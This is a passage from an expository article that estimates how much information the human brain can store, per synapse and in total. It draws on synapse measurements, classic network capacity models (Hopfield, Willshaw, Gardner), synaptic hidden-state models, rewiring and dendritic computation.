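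Bartol and colleagues cite a more direct measurement from the neocortex, where researchers compared the release probabilities of several synapses between the same two neurons. The probabilities were highly correlated, but their coefficient of variation was about ten times that of the CA1 spine heads, which would leave around 4 levels, or 2 bits. Some of the extra variability might come from the recordings, so 2 bits could be too low.

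### Drifting spines and two-state synapses

Spines also change size over time. According to Karbowski and Urban, small ones can disappear within days, while large ones can last for months or years. If paired spines drifted independently, they would grow apart, so the measured CV already includes any drift that has built up between them, which partly answers the worry about fluctuations. But continuing activity could keep bringing both spines back to the same size, in which case the match wouldn't show that either could hold its size for long without that activity.

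Karbowski and Urban think memories are stored across a population of synapses, so losing one connection matters little. They found that the distribution of spine-head diameters in the human hippocampus looks almost the same from age 2 to age 71. A stable distribution doesn't by itself preserve a memory, though. If two spines swapped sizes, the distribution wouldn't change, but any information that depended on which spine was larger would be lost.

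Another objection is that synapses in the cortex may switch between just two states, which would limit each to one bit. Samavat and colleagues report that Dorkenwald and colleagues found two broad peaks in spine volumes in the mouse visual cortex, one at small volumes and one at large, and that Motta and colleagues grouped paired synapses in the somatosensory cortex, which processes touch, into large and small ones.

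Two peaks in synapse size don't rule out finer differences within each peak. Samavat and colleagues reply that paired synapses within each peak in the visual cortex had highly correlated sizes, which would be unlikely if the remaining variation were pure noise. They expect these synapses to hold more than one bit, but this is still a guess because Dorkenwald and colleagues had not calculated the precision of the pairs. The number of bits per cortical synapse matters more for the brain's total than the exact figure for CA1, since most human synapses are in the neocortex.

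### Setting and reading a precise strength

A spike that reaches a synapse often fails to release any neurotransmitter, and it isn't obvious how such an unreliable device could acquire a precise strength. Bartol and colleagues suggest that it averages over many spikes. If each spike has a probability p of causing release, the number of spikes that brings the variation down to a given CV is

n = (1 − p) / (p × CV²)

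With p = 0.1 and a CV of 0.083, a synapse would need 1,306 spikes, which would take 22 minutes to arrive at one per second, or 52 seconds at 25 per second. A more reliable synapse with p = 0.5 would need only 145 spikes, or about two and a half minutes at one per second. These are minimum times because the calculation leaves out other sources of noise, such as the random opening of receptors.

Spines contain an enzyme, CaMKII, that helps trigger lasting changes in synapses and responds to calcium signals accumulated over minutes to hours. Averaging signals over such long periods is therefore a plausible explanation for how synapses reach such precise sizes.

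It doesn't explain how the brain reads the stored strengths. Bartol and colleagues accept that a single spike can't reveal a synapse's strength. Estimating it to within 8% from releases alone would again take hundreds or thousands of spikes, and people recall things too quickly for that. A neuron combines signals from many synapses at once, and what it can recover depends on the network as well as on the precision of each synapse.

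They also suggest that unreliable release may be useful. It could save energy, and it resembles dropout, a machine-learning technique that ignores a random part of a network at each training step so that the network doesn't fit its training data too closely.

A reasonable estimate of the brain's physical capacity is 2 to 4.7 bits per synapse, with a central value of about 3. The top of the range is the value for CA1, which has the most precise synapses of any region in these studies but only a small share of the brain's synapses. The bottom is close to the lowest measurements in the dentate gyrus and across mammals, and to the 2.2 bits that a synapse's history appears to explain in CA1. With 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses, the brain's total capacity would be 4 to 9.4 × 10¹⁴ bits, with a central value of about 6 × 10¹⁴. If neocortical synapses turn out to have only two usable strengths, the total would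 be closer to 2 × 10¹⁴ bits.

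## How much a network of synapses can store and recall

A microscope can examine synapses one at a time, but a neuron adds up thousands of inputs and either fires or doesn't. Suppose a neuron has 10,000 synapses that hold 4.7 bits each, for a physical capacity of 47,000 bits. Each recall produces a spike or no spike, which is at most one bit. To recover everything, the neuron would have to produce 47,000 independent and reliable responses to different input patterns, using the same 10,000 synapses for all of them. Even with the best possible weights, it can produce only about 20,000.

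Theorists work out how much a network can recall by storing random patterns in a model and calculating how many it can hold before recall fails. The classic results range from 0.10 to 2 bits per synapse, depending on the assumptions about weights, activity and learning.

### Hopfield's network

In John Hopfield's 1982 model, every neuron connects to every other neuron, and a memory is a random pattern in which about half the neurons are active. Storing a pattern raises the weight between two neurons by one unit if they are in the same state and lowers it by one unit otherwise. This is a form of Hebbian learning, in which the joint activity of two neurons determines how their synapse changes.

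Recall starts with a damaged copy of a pattern. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and switches on or off depending on the total, and the network repeats this until the neurons stop changing. The pattern being recalled pushes each neuron towards its correct state, while the other patterns stored in the same weights add noise. With 1,000 neurons and 140 patterns, the push is about 1,000 units and the noise has a standard deviation of √(140 × 1,000), or 374 units.

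Adding many more patterns makes recall collapse. Feng and Brunel (2021), in *Storage capacity of networks with discrete synapses and sparsely encoded memories*, give the limit as about 0.14 patterns per neuron. Each pattern contains one bit per neuron, so N neurons can store 0.14 × N² bits in roughly N² synapses, or 0.14 bits per synapse. (The two synapses between a pair of neurons always have equal weights in this model. Counting each pair once would double the figure to 0.28.)

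Measuring synapses individually can overstate how much information they store together, as the same network shows. After 140 patterns, each weight is the sum of 140 steps up or down, and the distribution of possible sums has an entropy of about 4.6 bits. Adding that up over the network's million synapses gives 4.6 million bits. But the patterns determine every weight and contain only 140,000 bits, so the weights together can't hold more than that. An estimate based on the distribution of spine sizes in a piece of brain could be too high for the same reason.

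Most of the precision in these weights is also unnecessary. Feng and Brunel cite a calculation by Haim Sompolinsky in which each synapse keeps only the sign of its final weight. This reduces the number of possible values for each weight from 141 to two, but the capacity falls only from 0.14 to 0.10 bits per synapse.

### Willshaw's binary network

In 1969, David Willshaw and colleagues described a network whose synapses are either off or on. It stores pairs of patterns, so that activating the first pattern of a pair in the input neurons recalls the second in the output neurons. Every synapse is off at first. Storing a pair switches on every synapse from an active input neuron to an active output neuron, and those synapses then stay on.

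*Quantum Lernmatrix*, a paper on a quantum version of this kind of memory, gives an example with five inputs, five outputs and 25 synapses. The first pair links inputs 1 and 5 to outputs 2, 3 and 4, which switches on six synapses. The second links inputs 2, 3 and 5 to outputs 1, 2 and 5, which requires nine. One of those was already on, so 14 synapses are now on.

Suppose the cue for the second pair is incomplete, with only inputs 2 and 5 active. Outputs 1, 2 and 5 each receive two signals, while outputs 3 and 4 each receive one. If an output needs a signal from every active input to fire, only outputs 1, 2 and 5 fire, and the network recalls the full pattern. There are ten ways to choose three outputs out of five, so each stored pattern contains log₂(10) ≈ 3.3 bits. Two patterns in 25 synapses therefore store about 0.27 bits per synapse.

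A third pair then links inputs 1 and 3 to outputs 1, 4 and 5. Inputs 1 and 5 are now both connected to every output, so the cue for the first pair makes all five outputs fire. The network can no longer recall the first pair correctly, even though eight of its 25 synapses are still off.

Larger networks can store more information per synapse if few neurons are active in each pattern. Suppose a network has n inputs and n outputs, each pattern has k active neurons, and pairs of patterns are stored until half the synapses are on. An output that should stay silent then has a (1/2)ᵏ chance of firing by accident. To keep false firings to about one per recall, k must be about log₂(n). It takes about 0.69 × n²/k² pairs to switch on half the synapses, where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. Each output pattern contains roughly k × log₂(n) = k² bits, so the n² synapses store about 0.69 × n² bits in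 total, or 0.69 bits each.

This result needs extremely sparse activity. *Quantum Lernmatrix* puts the best number of active neurons, k, at about log₂(n/4), which is 18 in a network of a million neurons. With 18 active, the network could store about 2.1 billion pairs, with roughly four neurons firing wrongly at each recall. The capacity is lower if all the stored patterns must be free of errors, as Dubreuil, Amit and Brunel (2014) point out in *Memory Capacity of Networks with Stochastic Binary Synapses*.

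### Gardner's limit

In 1987, Elizabeth Gardner calculated the most that a neuron could store under any learning rule. Her model neuron must give the correct yes-or-no answer to each of a set of random patterns. If its weights can take any value, it can do this for up to two patterns per input synapse. Each answer is one bit, so the limit is 2 bits per synapse. Feng and Brunel give a limit of 0.83 bits per synapse if each weight has only two possible values.

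Even when suitable weights exist, a brain may be unable to find them. *Memory capacity of neural network models* (Fusi, 2021) describes the perceptron algorithm, which will find them but needs repeated passes through all the patterns and a teacher that supplies the correct answers. Hopfield's rule needs neither, but it stores a fourteenth as much.

Whole networks can also exceed Gardner's limit. Morris and colleagues trained language models with many layers, which memorised 3.65 bits per parameter.

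| Model | Weights | Neurons active in a pattern | Errors allowed | Bits per synapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopfield | Any value | Half | A few wrong neurons | 0.14 |
| Hopfield, sign of weight only | Two values | Half | A few wrong neurons | 0.10 |
| Willshaw | Two values | Very few | About one wrong neuron per recall | 0.69 |
| Gardner | Any value | Half | None | 2 |
| Gardner, binary weights | Two values | Half | None | 0.83 |

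### Realistic activity and network size

The fraction of neurons active in a pattern in the brain lies between the half in Hopfield's model and the tiny fraction in Willshaw's. Feng and Brunel cite an estimate of about 1% for the human medial temporal lobe, a region that includes the hippocampus. They calculated how many patterns a network with two-valued weights and a Hebbian rule can store at any level of activity. At 1%, their formula gives about 2.6 patterns per neuron. Each pattern contains 0.08 bits per neuron, because most neurons are predictably silent, so the network stores about 0.2 bits per synapse. Continuous weights raise this by a factor of about 1.5, to 0.3 bits.

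These calculations assume an infinitely large network. Feng and Brunel simulated 4,000 neurons with 2% of them active, and their results agreed well with the theory. Network size matters more when activity is much sparser. Dubreuil and colleagues found that a network that is shown each pattern once reached only 20% to 40% of its theoretical capacity, even with tens of thousands of neurons. One reason is that the number of active neurons varies from pattern to pattern, which makes it hard to set a firing threshold that suits them all. Adding inhibition that tracks the total activity recovers part of the loss.

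### How new memories overwrite old ones

In the models above, learning stops before the network is full, but a brain goes on learning. Hopfield's network adds each new pattern to the weights without erasing anything, which requires weights that can grow forever. With such weights, the noise grows only with the square root of the number of patterns, so a memory can survive a number of later memories proportional to the number of synapses.

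Fusi writes that researchers discovered the problem in the early 1990s, during a project led by Daniel Amit to build an associative memory into an electronic chip. New memories overwrote old ones so quickly that the chip could store almost nothing.

Amit and Fusi analysed the problem in 1994 using synapses with two states. Suppose that a new memory changes a synapse with probability q, and that a synapse loses its old information whenever it changes. After t more memories, the share of synapses that still carry the first one is q × (1 − q)ᵗ. With N independent synapses, the strength of the memory relative to the noise is about √N times that share. If recall fails when this ratio drops below one, memories survive for the following number of later memories:

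| Synapses (N) | Fast learning (q = 1/2) | Slow learning (q = 2.7/√N) | Unlimited weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 6 | 37 | 10⁴ |
| 10⁸ | 12 | 3,700 | 10⁸ |
| 10¹⁴ | 22 | 3.7 million | 10¹⁴ |

With fast learning, a memory's lifetime grows only with the logarithm of N, so a whole brain's synapses hold it hardly longer than a single neuron's do. With slow learning, lifetime grows with √N, and 10¹⁴ synapses would hold a memory while 3.7 million more are stored, which takes about seven years at one a minute. But the slowly learned memory is faint. Its signal starts at only 2.7 times the noise, however many synapses there are, while fast learning with 10¹⁴ synapses starts at five million times the noise.

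The table assumes that every memory affects the whole network. If each memory involves only a few neurons, it leaves most synapses unchanged and older memories last longer. Feng and Brunel report that, with sufficiently sparse activity, two-state synapses can again store on the order of one bit each, even while learning continuously. Without sparse activity, the information per synapse falls towards zero as the network grows. More complicated synapses also help. *Computational principles of biological memory* (2015) describes a model in which their internal variables extend memory lifetimes by several orders of magnitude.

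### Why more weight levels may not help

The rat CA1 measurements suggest that a synapse can have about 26 distinguishable sizes. Barrett and van Rossum (2008), in *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses*, found that when a neuron learns continuously, synapses with many sizes can lose the large storage advantage they should otherwise have over synapses with two.

They modelled one neuron that receives a stream of random patterns and must later distinguish the patterns it has seen from new ones. A perfectly recognised pattern counts as one bit and a completely forgotten one as zero. They added up the information about all past patterns, divided it by the number of synapses, and searched for the learning rule that maximised the result.

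If the neuron has few synapses, each stores up to 0.11 bits, and the number of weight levels makes almost no difference. Extra levels make a memory last longer, because erasing it takes more steps, but they also make it fainter, because each step is a smaller part of the range. The two effects cancel exactly in several learning rules that Barrett and van Rossum compare.

If the neuron has many synapses, the information per synapse falls in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of synapses. Extra levels do help in this case. An earlier version of the work, *Shannon Information Capacity of Discrete Synapses* (Barrett and van Rossum, 2008), gives a formula in which capacity is proportional to the number of levels minus one, so going from two levels to three doubles it. The gain then tapers off, and even unbounded continuous weights reach only 0.11 bits in the same task.

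The boundary between "few" and "many" depends on how sparse the patterns are. If each pattern activates 0.5% of the inputs, the boundary for two-level synapses is near 10,000 synapses, about the number on a hippocampal neuron. The formulas on either side of the boundary give about 0.03 and 0.01 bits per synapse.

These figures are low partly because recognition is a simple task in which each pattern contributes at most one bit. By the same measure, Willshaw's network scores at most 0.11 bits instead of 0.69. When Barrett and van Rossum trained their neuron to give a high output to half the patterns and a low output to the rest, capacity roughly doubled for dense patterns and quadrupled for sparse ones.

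In the model, the best learning rule leaves 67% of two-state synapses in the weaker state with sparse patterns and few synapses, and 50% with many synapses. Barrett and van Rossum cite an experiment on real synapses that found about 80%. This fits the sparse case better, but the support is slight because other learning rules could also leave most synapses in the weaker state.

### Information held jointly by many synapses

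All the figures above come from dividing the total information a network stores by its number of synapses. Fan and Mysore (2024) object that this average hides differences between synapses and ignores information that synapses store jointly. In *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities*, they instead calculate how much information the weights contain about a stored pattern, without simulating recall.

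Their network uses a Hebbian rule in which each weight is the sum, over all patterns, of the product of the activities of the two neurons it connects. The activities follow a log-normal distribution, so a few neurons are much more active than the rest. To measure how much a single weight reveals about one pattern, they calculate how much knowing that pattern narrows the spread of the weight's possible values.

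If all activities are independent and their logarithms have a standard deviation of 1, the formula gives 0.12 bits about any one pattern when the network holds ten patterns and 0.008 bits when it holds 100. Each synapse carries very little information about any particular memory because it contains traces of all of them.

Fan and Mysore's main finding is that the synapses together carry more information about a pattern than the sum of what each carries alone. For example, suppose two synapses are each on or off at random, and a memory depends on whether they match. Each synapse alone carries no information about the memory, but together they carry one bit.

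Physical capacity is still limited by the number of possible arrangements, which is four for the two synapses in the example, so they hold at most two bits. But measuring the information each synapse carries about a memory on its own, and adding up the results, can miss most of what the network stores about it. The framework also assumes an ideal observer with direct access to every synapse, so its figures don't measure how much a network could recall.

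### From physical to retrievable capacity

A reasonable estimate of the brain's retrievable capacity is 0.3 bits per synapse, within a range of 0.1 to 0.7. The central value comes from Feng and Brunel's model with continuous weights and 1% of neurons active, which combines realistic activity with a simple learning rule. The upper end of the range is Willshaw's limit, and the lower end is close to the result for Hopfield's network with two-valued weights. Capacity could fall below this range if synapses have only two states and learn continuously, unless sparse activity or more complicated internal states protect old memories.

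With 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses, the brain's retrievable capacity would be about 6 × 10¹³ bits (range 2 × 10¹³ to 1.4 × 10¹⁴). That is a tenth of the central estimate of physical capacity, 6 × 10¹⁴ bits.

The usable fraction is only roughly a tenth. It shrinks as the estimate of physical capacity grows, because in these models finer weights add little to what a network can recall. A recallable 0.3 bits per synapse is 15% of physical capacity if each synapse holds 2 bits, and 6% if each holds 4.7. The dispute over whether a synapse has 4 sizes or 26 therefore matters much less for retrievable capacity than for physical capacity.

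The learning rule matters more. Every model behind the 0.3-bit estimate uses a simple Hebbian rule, but Gardner's limit and the language models both show that better training can store several times as much in each weight. Artificial networks learn by backpropagation, which calculates how each weight contributed to an error and adjusts that weight. Fusi finds it hard to imagine how a brain could do this, although several groups are working on more biologically plausible versions. If the brain has an equally effective method, 0.3 bits per synapse is too low.

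## What extra synaptic states and rewiring add

The estimates so far treat a synapse as a fixed connection with one adjustable number, its weight. Real synapses also change for seconds at a time, have internal chemistry that doesn't show in their strength, and appear and disappear. Any of these could raise the brain's capacity, but only if it stores lasting information that the weights don't already hold.

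### Changes that fade within minutes

Short-term plasticity changes a synapse's strength for a few milliseconds to a few minutes. *Theoretical models of synaptic short term plasticity* distinguishes it from the slower changes behind learning because it directly affects what a circuit is computing at the time.

Short-term synaptic plasticity takes two main forms, depression and facilitation. In depression, spikes arrive faster than the synapse can refill its stock of release-ready vesicles, so each spike releases less neurotransmitter than the one before. In facilitation, later spikes in a burst have a larger effect than the first.

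The same synapse can show both depression and facilitation. *Progressive overfilling of readily releasable pool underlies short-term facilitation* found that in the rat medial prefrontal cortex, slow stimulation produced gradual facilitation, while fast stimulation produced strong depression followed by rapid facilitation. Calcium speeds up the refilling of release sites until they hold more vesicles than they do at rest. Reducing the protein synaptotagmin 7 in these neurons abolished the facilitation and impaired trace fear learning, in which a gap separates a warning signal from an unpleasant event.

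Short-term plasticity fades too quickly to count as stored information. *Spike frequency adaptation supports network computations on temporally dispersed information* cites an average time constant of 507 milliseconds for facilitation in the rodent medial prefrontal cortex. At that rate, 14% of the effect remains after one second and 2% after two. Facilitation might help with working memory, which *Simulations of working memory spiking networks driven by short-term plasticity* describes as limited to a few items and probably not dependent on structural change. Short-term plasticity enlarges the brain's working state, which is most like an artificial network's activity during a calculation, not its parameters.

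Short-term plasticity can also help a network recall what it has stored. Del Gaudio, Ghimenti and Ganguli (2025), in *Short-term plasticity recalls forgotten memories through a trampoline mechanism*, added a short-lived Hebbian change to a Hopfield network, so that neurons that were active together temporarily strengthened their connection. This raised the network's critical capacity only slightly. Above that capacity, an ordinary Hopfield network that starts near a stored pattern moves closer to it and then drifts away. The short-term changes stabilize states the network has just visited, which can trap it near the pattern.

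The extra connections only record the network's recent activity, so the long-term weights still supply all the stored information. The result suggests that a network can recall more than the static limits allow if it starts close enough to the right pattern.

The exception is when learning changes the settings of short-term plasticity. *Emerging phenomena in neural networks with dynamic synapses and their computational implications* describes an experiment on cortical synapses in which LTP increased the response to the first spike in a series but left the steady response unchanged. A higher chance of vesicle release could explain this. Suppose a synapse has room for ten vesicles, and 2% of the empty places refill between spikes. If each spike releases 20% of the available vesicles, the first releases 2 and later ones settle at about 0.19 each. If learning raises the share to 40%, the first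 spike releases 4, but later ones still settle at about 0.19 because the refill rate limits them.

A learned release setting could last as long as any other effect of LTP, so it counts as storage. But it probably adds little to an estimate based on spine size, which already includes much of this information because synapses on larger spines tend to have a higher chance of release.

### The cascade model

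A synapse can also have hidden states, internal conditions that don't alter its present strength but affect how it responds to later activity. Theorists proposed them to avoid the trade-off between how strong a memory is and how long it lasts before new ones overwrite it.

Fusi, Drew and Abbott published the cascade model in 2005, and Fusi explains it in his later review. Each synapse is either strong or weak, and each strength has a series of hidden levels. At the top level, a synapse changes strength almost every time it receives a signal to do so. If a strong synapse receives another strengthening signal, it may move down a level, where it is just as strong but harder to weaken. If it does weaken, it moves to the top level of the weak series and becomes easy to change again.

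If the chance of changing strength is 1 at the top level and halves at each level below, a synapse at the tenth level has a 1-in-512 chance of weakening in response to activity that would weaken a top-level synapse. This lets synapses at the top record new memories quickly while those at the bottom preserve old ones.

With N independent synapses, both the initial strength of a memory and its lifetime grow in proportion to √N. Simple synapses can achieve either scaling, but not both. The memory's strength also falls as 1/t, where t is its age, instead of exponentially.

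Fusi points out that a mixture of simple synapses, some fast and some slow, has the same scaling. Moving synapses between levels makes memories several times stronger or longer-lived, but the advantage doesn't grow with the size of the network.

### Coupled variables

A second model, which Benna and Fusi published in 2016, scales better. Their preprint, *Computational principles of biological memory*, compares a synapse to a row of beakers connected by tubes. The liquid level in the first beaker represents the synapse's weight. Strengthening the synapse adds liquid to that beaker, weakening it removes some, and the change then spreads along the row. Liquid also flows back, so the beakers further along, which change more slowly, pull the weight towards its long-term average.

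If beaker k has area C(k), its level u(k) changes at the rate

[g(k−1) × (u(k−1) − u(k)) + g(k) × (u(k+1) − u(k))] / C(k)

where g(k) is the width of the tube to the next beaker. With identical beakers and tubes, a memory fades in proportion to 1/√t, which is close to the slowest decay possible without weights growing out of control. But this requires an unrealistic number of beakers, up to the square root of the number of synapses.

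Merging beakers into larger ones, each twice the size of the last, lets a short row cover a long period. With that change alone, the liquid levels out too quickly and the decay returns to 1/t. Making each tube half as wide as the one before restores the slower decay. The longest timescale is then 2^(2m+1) memories for m beakers, so each extra beaker quadruples it. Twelve beakers give a timescale of about 34 million memories, or 64 years at one memory a minute.

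*Computational models of long term plasticity and memory* (2017) gives a memory lifetime proportional to N/log N for this model. The table compares the four kinds of synapse for a neuron with 10,000 synapses. It leaves out constant factors, so the numbers show only rough relative sizes.

| Synapse | Initial strength relative to noise | Later memories survived |
|---|---|---|
| Simple, fast | √N = 100 | log N ≈ 9 |
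| Simple, slow | 1 | √N = 100 |
| Cascade | √N = 100 | √N = 100 |
| Coupled variables | √(N/log N) ≈ 33 | N/log N ≈ 1,100 |

The preprint claims a potential gain of almost 10⁷ in memory capacity for a brain with 10¹⁴ synapses, which is the ratio of N to √N, where N is the number of synapses. Including the logarithm reduces the gain to about 300,000. Even that figure is misleading for an associative network. Its neurons all receive nearly the same inputs, so the relevant N, as the preprint explains, is the number of synapses on each neuron. With 10,000 synapses per neuron, the table shows an elevenfold gain.

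### Longer retention or more bits

Lahiri and Ganguli, in *A memory frontier for complex synapses* (2013), calculated how much hidden states could achieve in any design. Their synapse has M internal states, each either strong or weak, and activity moves it between states with fixed probabilities. They proved that a memory's initial strength can't exceed √N times the noise. They also proved that if recall fails once the signal falls to the level of the noise, a memory survives at most

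√N × (M − 1) / e

later memories, where e is about 2.718. For 10,000 synapses with two states, the limit is 37, exactly what slow learning achieves in the simple model.

For a memory to survive 1,100 later ones, each of those synapses needs at least 31 states, or about 5 bits. In a recognition task, where each memory counts for at most one bit, the neuron recalls about 1,100 bits using 10,000 synapses, or 0.11 bits per synapse. The rest of each synapse's 5 bits preserves those memories but doesn't add to what the neuron can recall.

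A real synapse would probably need more than the minimum. Benna and Fusi note in *Efficient online learning with low-precision synaptic variables* (2017) that the designs with the longest memory lifetimes barely record new memories. They also calculate that a practical synapse with seven timescales, built on a chip, would need 35 bits of digital memory under the biological model if each variable has 32 levels, and 21 bits under the alternative that uses the least memory. These synapses can retain a memory while up to about 270 million later ones are stored.

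So hidden states could greatly increase physical capacity, but their effect on retrievable capacity is to recover what overwriting would have destroyed. Under continuous learning, about 100 memories on 10,000 simple synapses amount to 0.01 bits per synapse. Raising that to 0.11 is a large improvement, but 0.11 is the most that Barrett and van Rossum found for unlimited weights in such a task. The central estimate of 0.3 recallable bits per synapse already ignores overwriting, so multiplying it by a factor for hidden states would count the same benefit twice.

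Barrett and van Rossum also tested a cascade synapse directly. They gave it six states, optimised its behaviour and compared it with two simpler designs. It always stored more than a two-state synapse but less than one with six different strengths, except that all three performed equally when the neuron had few synapses. For a fixed number of states, visible differences in strength were therefore at least as useful as hidden ones. (They tested only one small cascade, and larger ones might do better.)

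### Evidence for hidden states

Some experiments suggest that synapses have internal states. Fusi cites evidence that synapses become harder to weaken after a long series of strengthening events, as both models predict. According to the 2015 preprint, models need at least three variables per synapse to describe experimental results on synaptic plasticity.

The number of molecules at a synapse is a poor guide to the number of states it can hold. Fusi writes that excitatory synapses contain more than 1,000 kinds of protein on the receiving side, fewer than 10% of them neurotransmitter receptors. But proteins last only hours to months, so preserving a single state takes many of them. One proposal involves CaMKII, an enzyme that helps trigger lasting synaptic changes. If most copies at a synapse are active, they activate each new copy that arrives. Otherwise, new copies stay inactive. A synapse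 has only tens of CaMKII molecules, and in this scheme they together hold one bit.

The preprint suggests that the fastest variables could instead be in the hippocampus and the slowest in long-range connections in the cortex, with repeated activity transferring memories between them. If so, a count of the brain's synaptic weights already includes the slow variables, so they add nothing to the total.

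Behaviour provides only weak evidence for these models. Both predict that memories fade according to a power law, and people's forgetting often follows one, but the exponent varies between experiments. A more direct test would be to strengthen and weaken a synapse in random order about 1,000 times. In the coupled model, the correlation between the synapse's earlier and later strengths should fall linearly with the logarithm of the time between them. This test would be difficult because strengthening and weakening would have to stay balanced throughout.

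### How many bits the wiring can hold

Experience can also determine where synapses are. A potential synapse is a place where an axon passes close enough to a dendrite for a new spine to connect them. The filling fraction is the share of these places that have a synapse.

If a fraction f of the sites have synapses and every arrangement is equally likely, each site holds

−f × log₂(f) − (1 − f) × log₂(1 − f) bits.

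When f is a quarter, this is 0.81 bits per site. There are then four sites for each existing synapse, so the wiring holds about 3.2 bits per synapse, slightly more than the central estimate of 3 bits for its weight. The two can be added because the wiring specifies which synapses exist and the weights specify only how strong those synapses are.

Knoblauch and colleagues give a much higher upper limit, the base-2 logarithm of the number of targets a synapse could connect to. With 1,000 possible targets, the limit is about 10 bits per synapse. It applies when synapses can be placed almost independently, which requires most sites to be empty. When synapses fill a quarter of the sites, many independent placements would overlap. Swapping two identical synapses also stores nothing, because the network stays the same.

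Even 3.2 bits per synapse is too high if the same two neurons can connect at several sites. Knoblauch and colleagues estimate around five to ten such sites for connected neighbouring cortical neurons. Suppose each pair has five sites, synapses fill a quarter of them at random, and only the number of synapses between the two neurons matters. Each pair then holds 1.9 bits, or about 1.5 bits per synapse, instead of the 4.1 bits it would hold if exact positions also mattered. Positions could matter if different parts of a dendrite process their inputs separately.

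These figures also assume that experience determines all the wiring. Genes, chance and early development determine part of it, and that part holds no learned information.

### Recalling information from the wiring

Knoblauch and colleagues modelled how a network could learn by rewiring. Each potential synapse is either absent, present but silent (with a weight of zero), or present and consolidated. New synapses grow at random, and repeated activity consolidates those that help store a memory. The network replaces some silent synapses with new ones elsewhere, so the total stays constant while synapses gradually accumulate where they are useful.

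In one small example, a fully connected Willshaw network with seven inputs and seven outputs has 49 synapses. After it has learned a set of memories, only 28 are on. Removing the other 21 doesn't affect recall, and it raises the information per remaining synapse by a factor of 1.75.

The Willshaw calculation can be extended to any filling fraction. Suppose every pair of neurons has one potential site, and useful synapses fill a fraction f of the sites. With k neurons active in a pattern, the chance of an accidental firing is fᵏ instead of (1/2)ᵏ, so k must be log₂(n)/log₂(1/f) for n outputs instead of log₂(n). Multiplying the number of stored pairs by the information in each gives a capacity of

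−ln(1 − f) × log₂(1/f) bits per site.

| Sites with a useful synapse | Physical bits per synapse, from wiring | Recallable bits per synapse |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.7 | 3.5 |
| 25% | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.4 |

With a quarter of the sites filled, a network with rewiring could recall 2.3 bits per synapse, 3.3 times the 0.69 bits of the best network without it. Knoblauch and colleagues conclude that the contribution of weights might even be negligible compared with that of wiring.

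This conclusion depends on the strong assumptions that memories are random and that each involves very few active neurons. To reach the highest capacity, the network must also receive a signal marking the synapses needed for all its memories, and the signal must continue while the synapses move. But a person's experiences come one after another, and later ones may need sites that earlier memories already use.

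In a simulation with 25 groups of memories presented one after another, the rewiring network kept its early memories but became worse at learning new ones as it filled up. Without rewiring, the network showed catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning destroys old memories.

The model also reproduces the spacing effect, the finding that people learn better from several short sessions than from one long one. In the model, waiting between sessions gives useful new synapses time to grow. This only weakly supports the model, because the beaker model reproduces the effect without rewiring.

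### How long new connections last

Rewiring can store a memory only if the connections last. Knoblauch and colleagues cite a lifetime of a few days for unstable spines in adult animals. If such spines last four days on average and disappear at a constant rate, fewer than one in 1,000 remains after a month. These spines provide opportunities for learning, but they can't hold information for years unless they stabilise, as some large spines do.

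Knoblauch and colleagues report that the share of unstable synapses declines with age, while the total number of synapses stays almost constant through adulthood. Learning a new motor skill can temporarily increase the number of connections in the relevant area. An adult brain can therefore rewire to some extent, but only a minority of its synapses may be unstable at any time.

Rewiring over a lifetime could store more information than synaptic turnover in adulthood suggests. Synaptic density in the frontal cortex falls by about a third between early childhood and adulthood. If a third of the synapses disappear and which ones disappear depends on experience, the pattern of losses could store at most 1.4 bits per surviving synapse. This estimate is rough because the brain also grows and forms new synapses during the same period.

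Silent synapses lower the estimate, because wiring can affect behaviour only through synapses that transmit signals. If synapses filled a quarter of the sites and a quarter of those synapses were silent, the pattern of working connections would hold 2.8 bits per existing synapse instead of 3.2. The share of silent synapses therefore has little effect on physical capacity unless it is very large. It matters more for how quickly an adult can learn, because silent synapses are available for new memories. Knoblauch and colleagues acknowledge evidence that some silent synapses are quite stable and that some strong ones disappear, at least during development, so neither silence nor strength reliably predicts how long a synapse will last.

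### A multiplier for plasticity

A reasonable multiplier for all three kinds of plasticity combined is 1.5, with a range of 1 to 3. It applies to both physical and retrievable capacity, though for different reasons.

The estimate of physical capacity starts with 3 bits per synapse for weight. At the low end, wiring adds 1.5 bits, which multiplies capacity by 1.5. At the high end, wiring adds 3.2 bits and two hidden on-off variables add another 2, which multiplies capacity by 2.7. A synapse with 35 bits of internal state would hold several times more than the top of this range, but the evidence for at least three variables is far from enough to show that real synapses have seven, each with 32 levels.

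For retrievable capacity, the multiplier comes almost entirely from rewiring. The Willshaw calculation suggests that rewiring would multiply capacity by 3.3 if experience could move every synapse. If experience could move only a quarter of them and the rest gained nothing, the multiplier would be about 1.6. The quarter is a guess, and if the brain's wiring mostly reflects early development, the multiplier would be close to 1.

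With 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses, the central multiplier raises physical capacity from 6 × 10¹⁴ to 9 × 10¹⁴ bits and retrievable capacity from 6 × 10¹³ to 9 × 10¹³ bits.

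## What could be stored inside the neuron

The estimates so far treat a neuron as a device that adds up its inputs and fires if the total is high enough. Real neurons do some of their processing in the dendrites, can become more or less excitable, and contain long molecules that could in principle hold a lot of information. Some researchers think memories are stored in one or more of these features as well as in synapses, or even instead of them.

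### Dendritic branches as separate units

Synapses on the same dendritic branch can amplify one another. Many excitatory synapses have NMDA receptors, which pass more current when nearby activity has already raised the voltage. If enough neighbouring synapses are active together, they can set off a local surge called an NMDA spike. *Impact of dendritic non-linearities on the computational capabilities of neurons* (Lauditi, Malatesta and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments on pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex, in which inputs to one branch combined in a strongly nonlinear way while the outputs of different branches added up linearly.

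The position of a synapse can hold information. Suppose four axons, A, B, C and D, each make one synapse on a neuron with two branches. Each branch has room for two synapses and responds only when both are active. If A and B share a branch, the neuron responds to A and B together but not to A and C. If A and C share a branch, it responds to A and C together but not to A and B. There are three ways to pair the axons, so the arrangement holds log₂(3), or about 1.6 bits, even if all four synapses are equally strong. A neuron that only added up its inputs would behave the same way in all three cases.

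In *Memory Capacity of Linear vs. Nonlinear Models of Dendritic Integration*, Poirazi and Mel calculated how much capacity a neuron gains when learning can choose the branch for each input. Their model neuron has m branches with k synapses each, and each synapse can come from any of d axons. All synapses are equally strong, but an axon can have a larger effect by making several.

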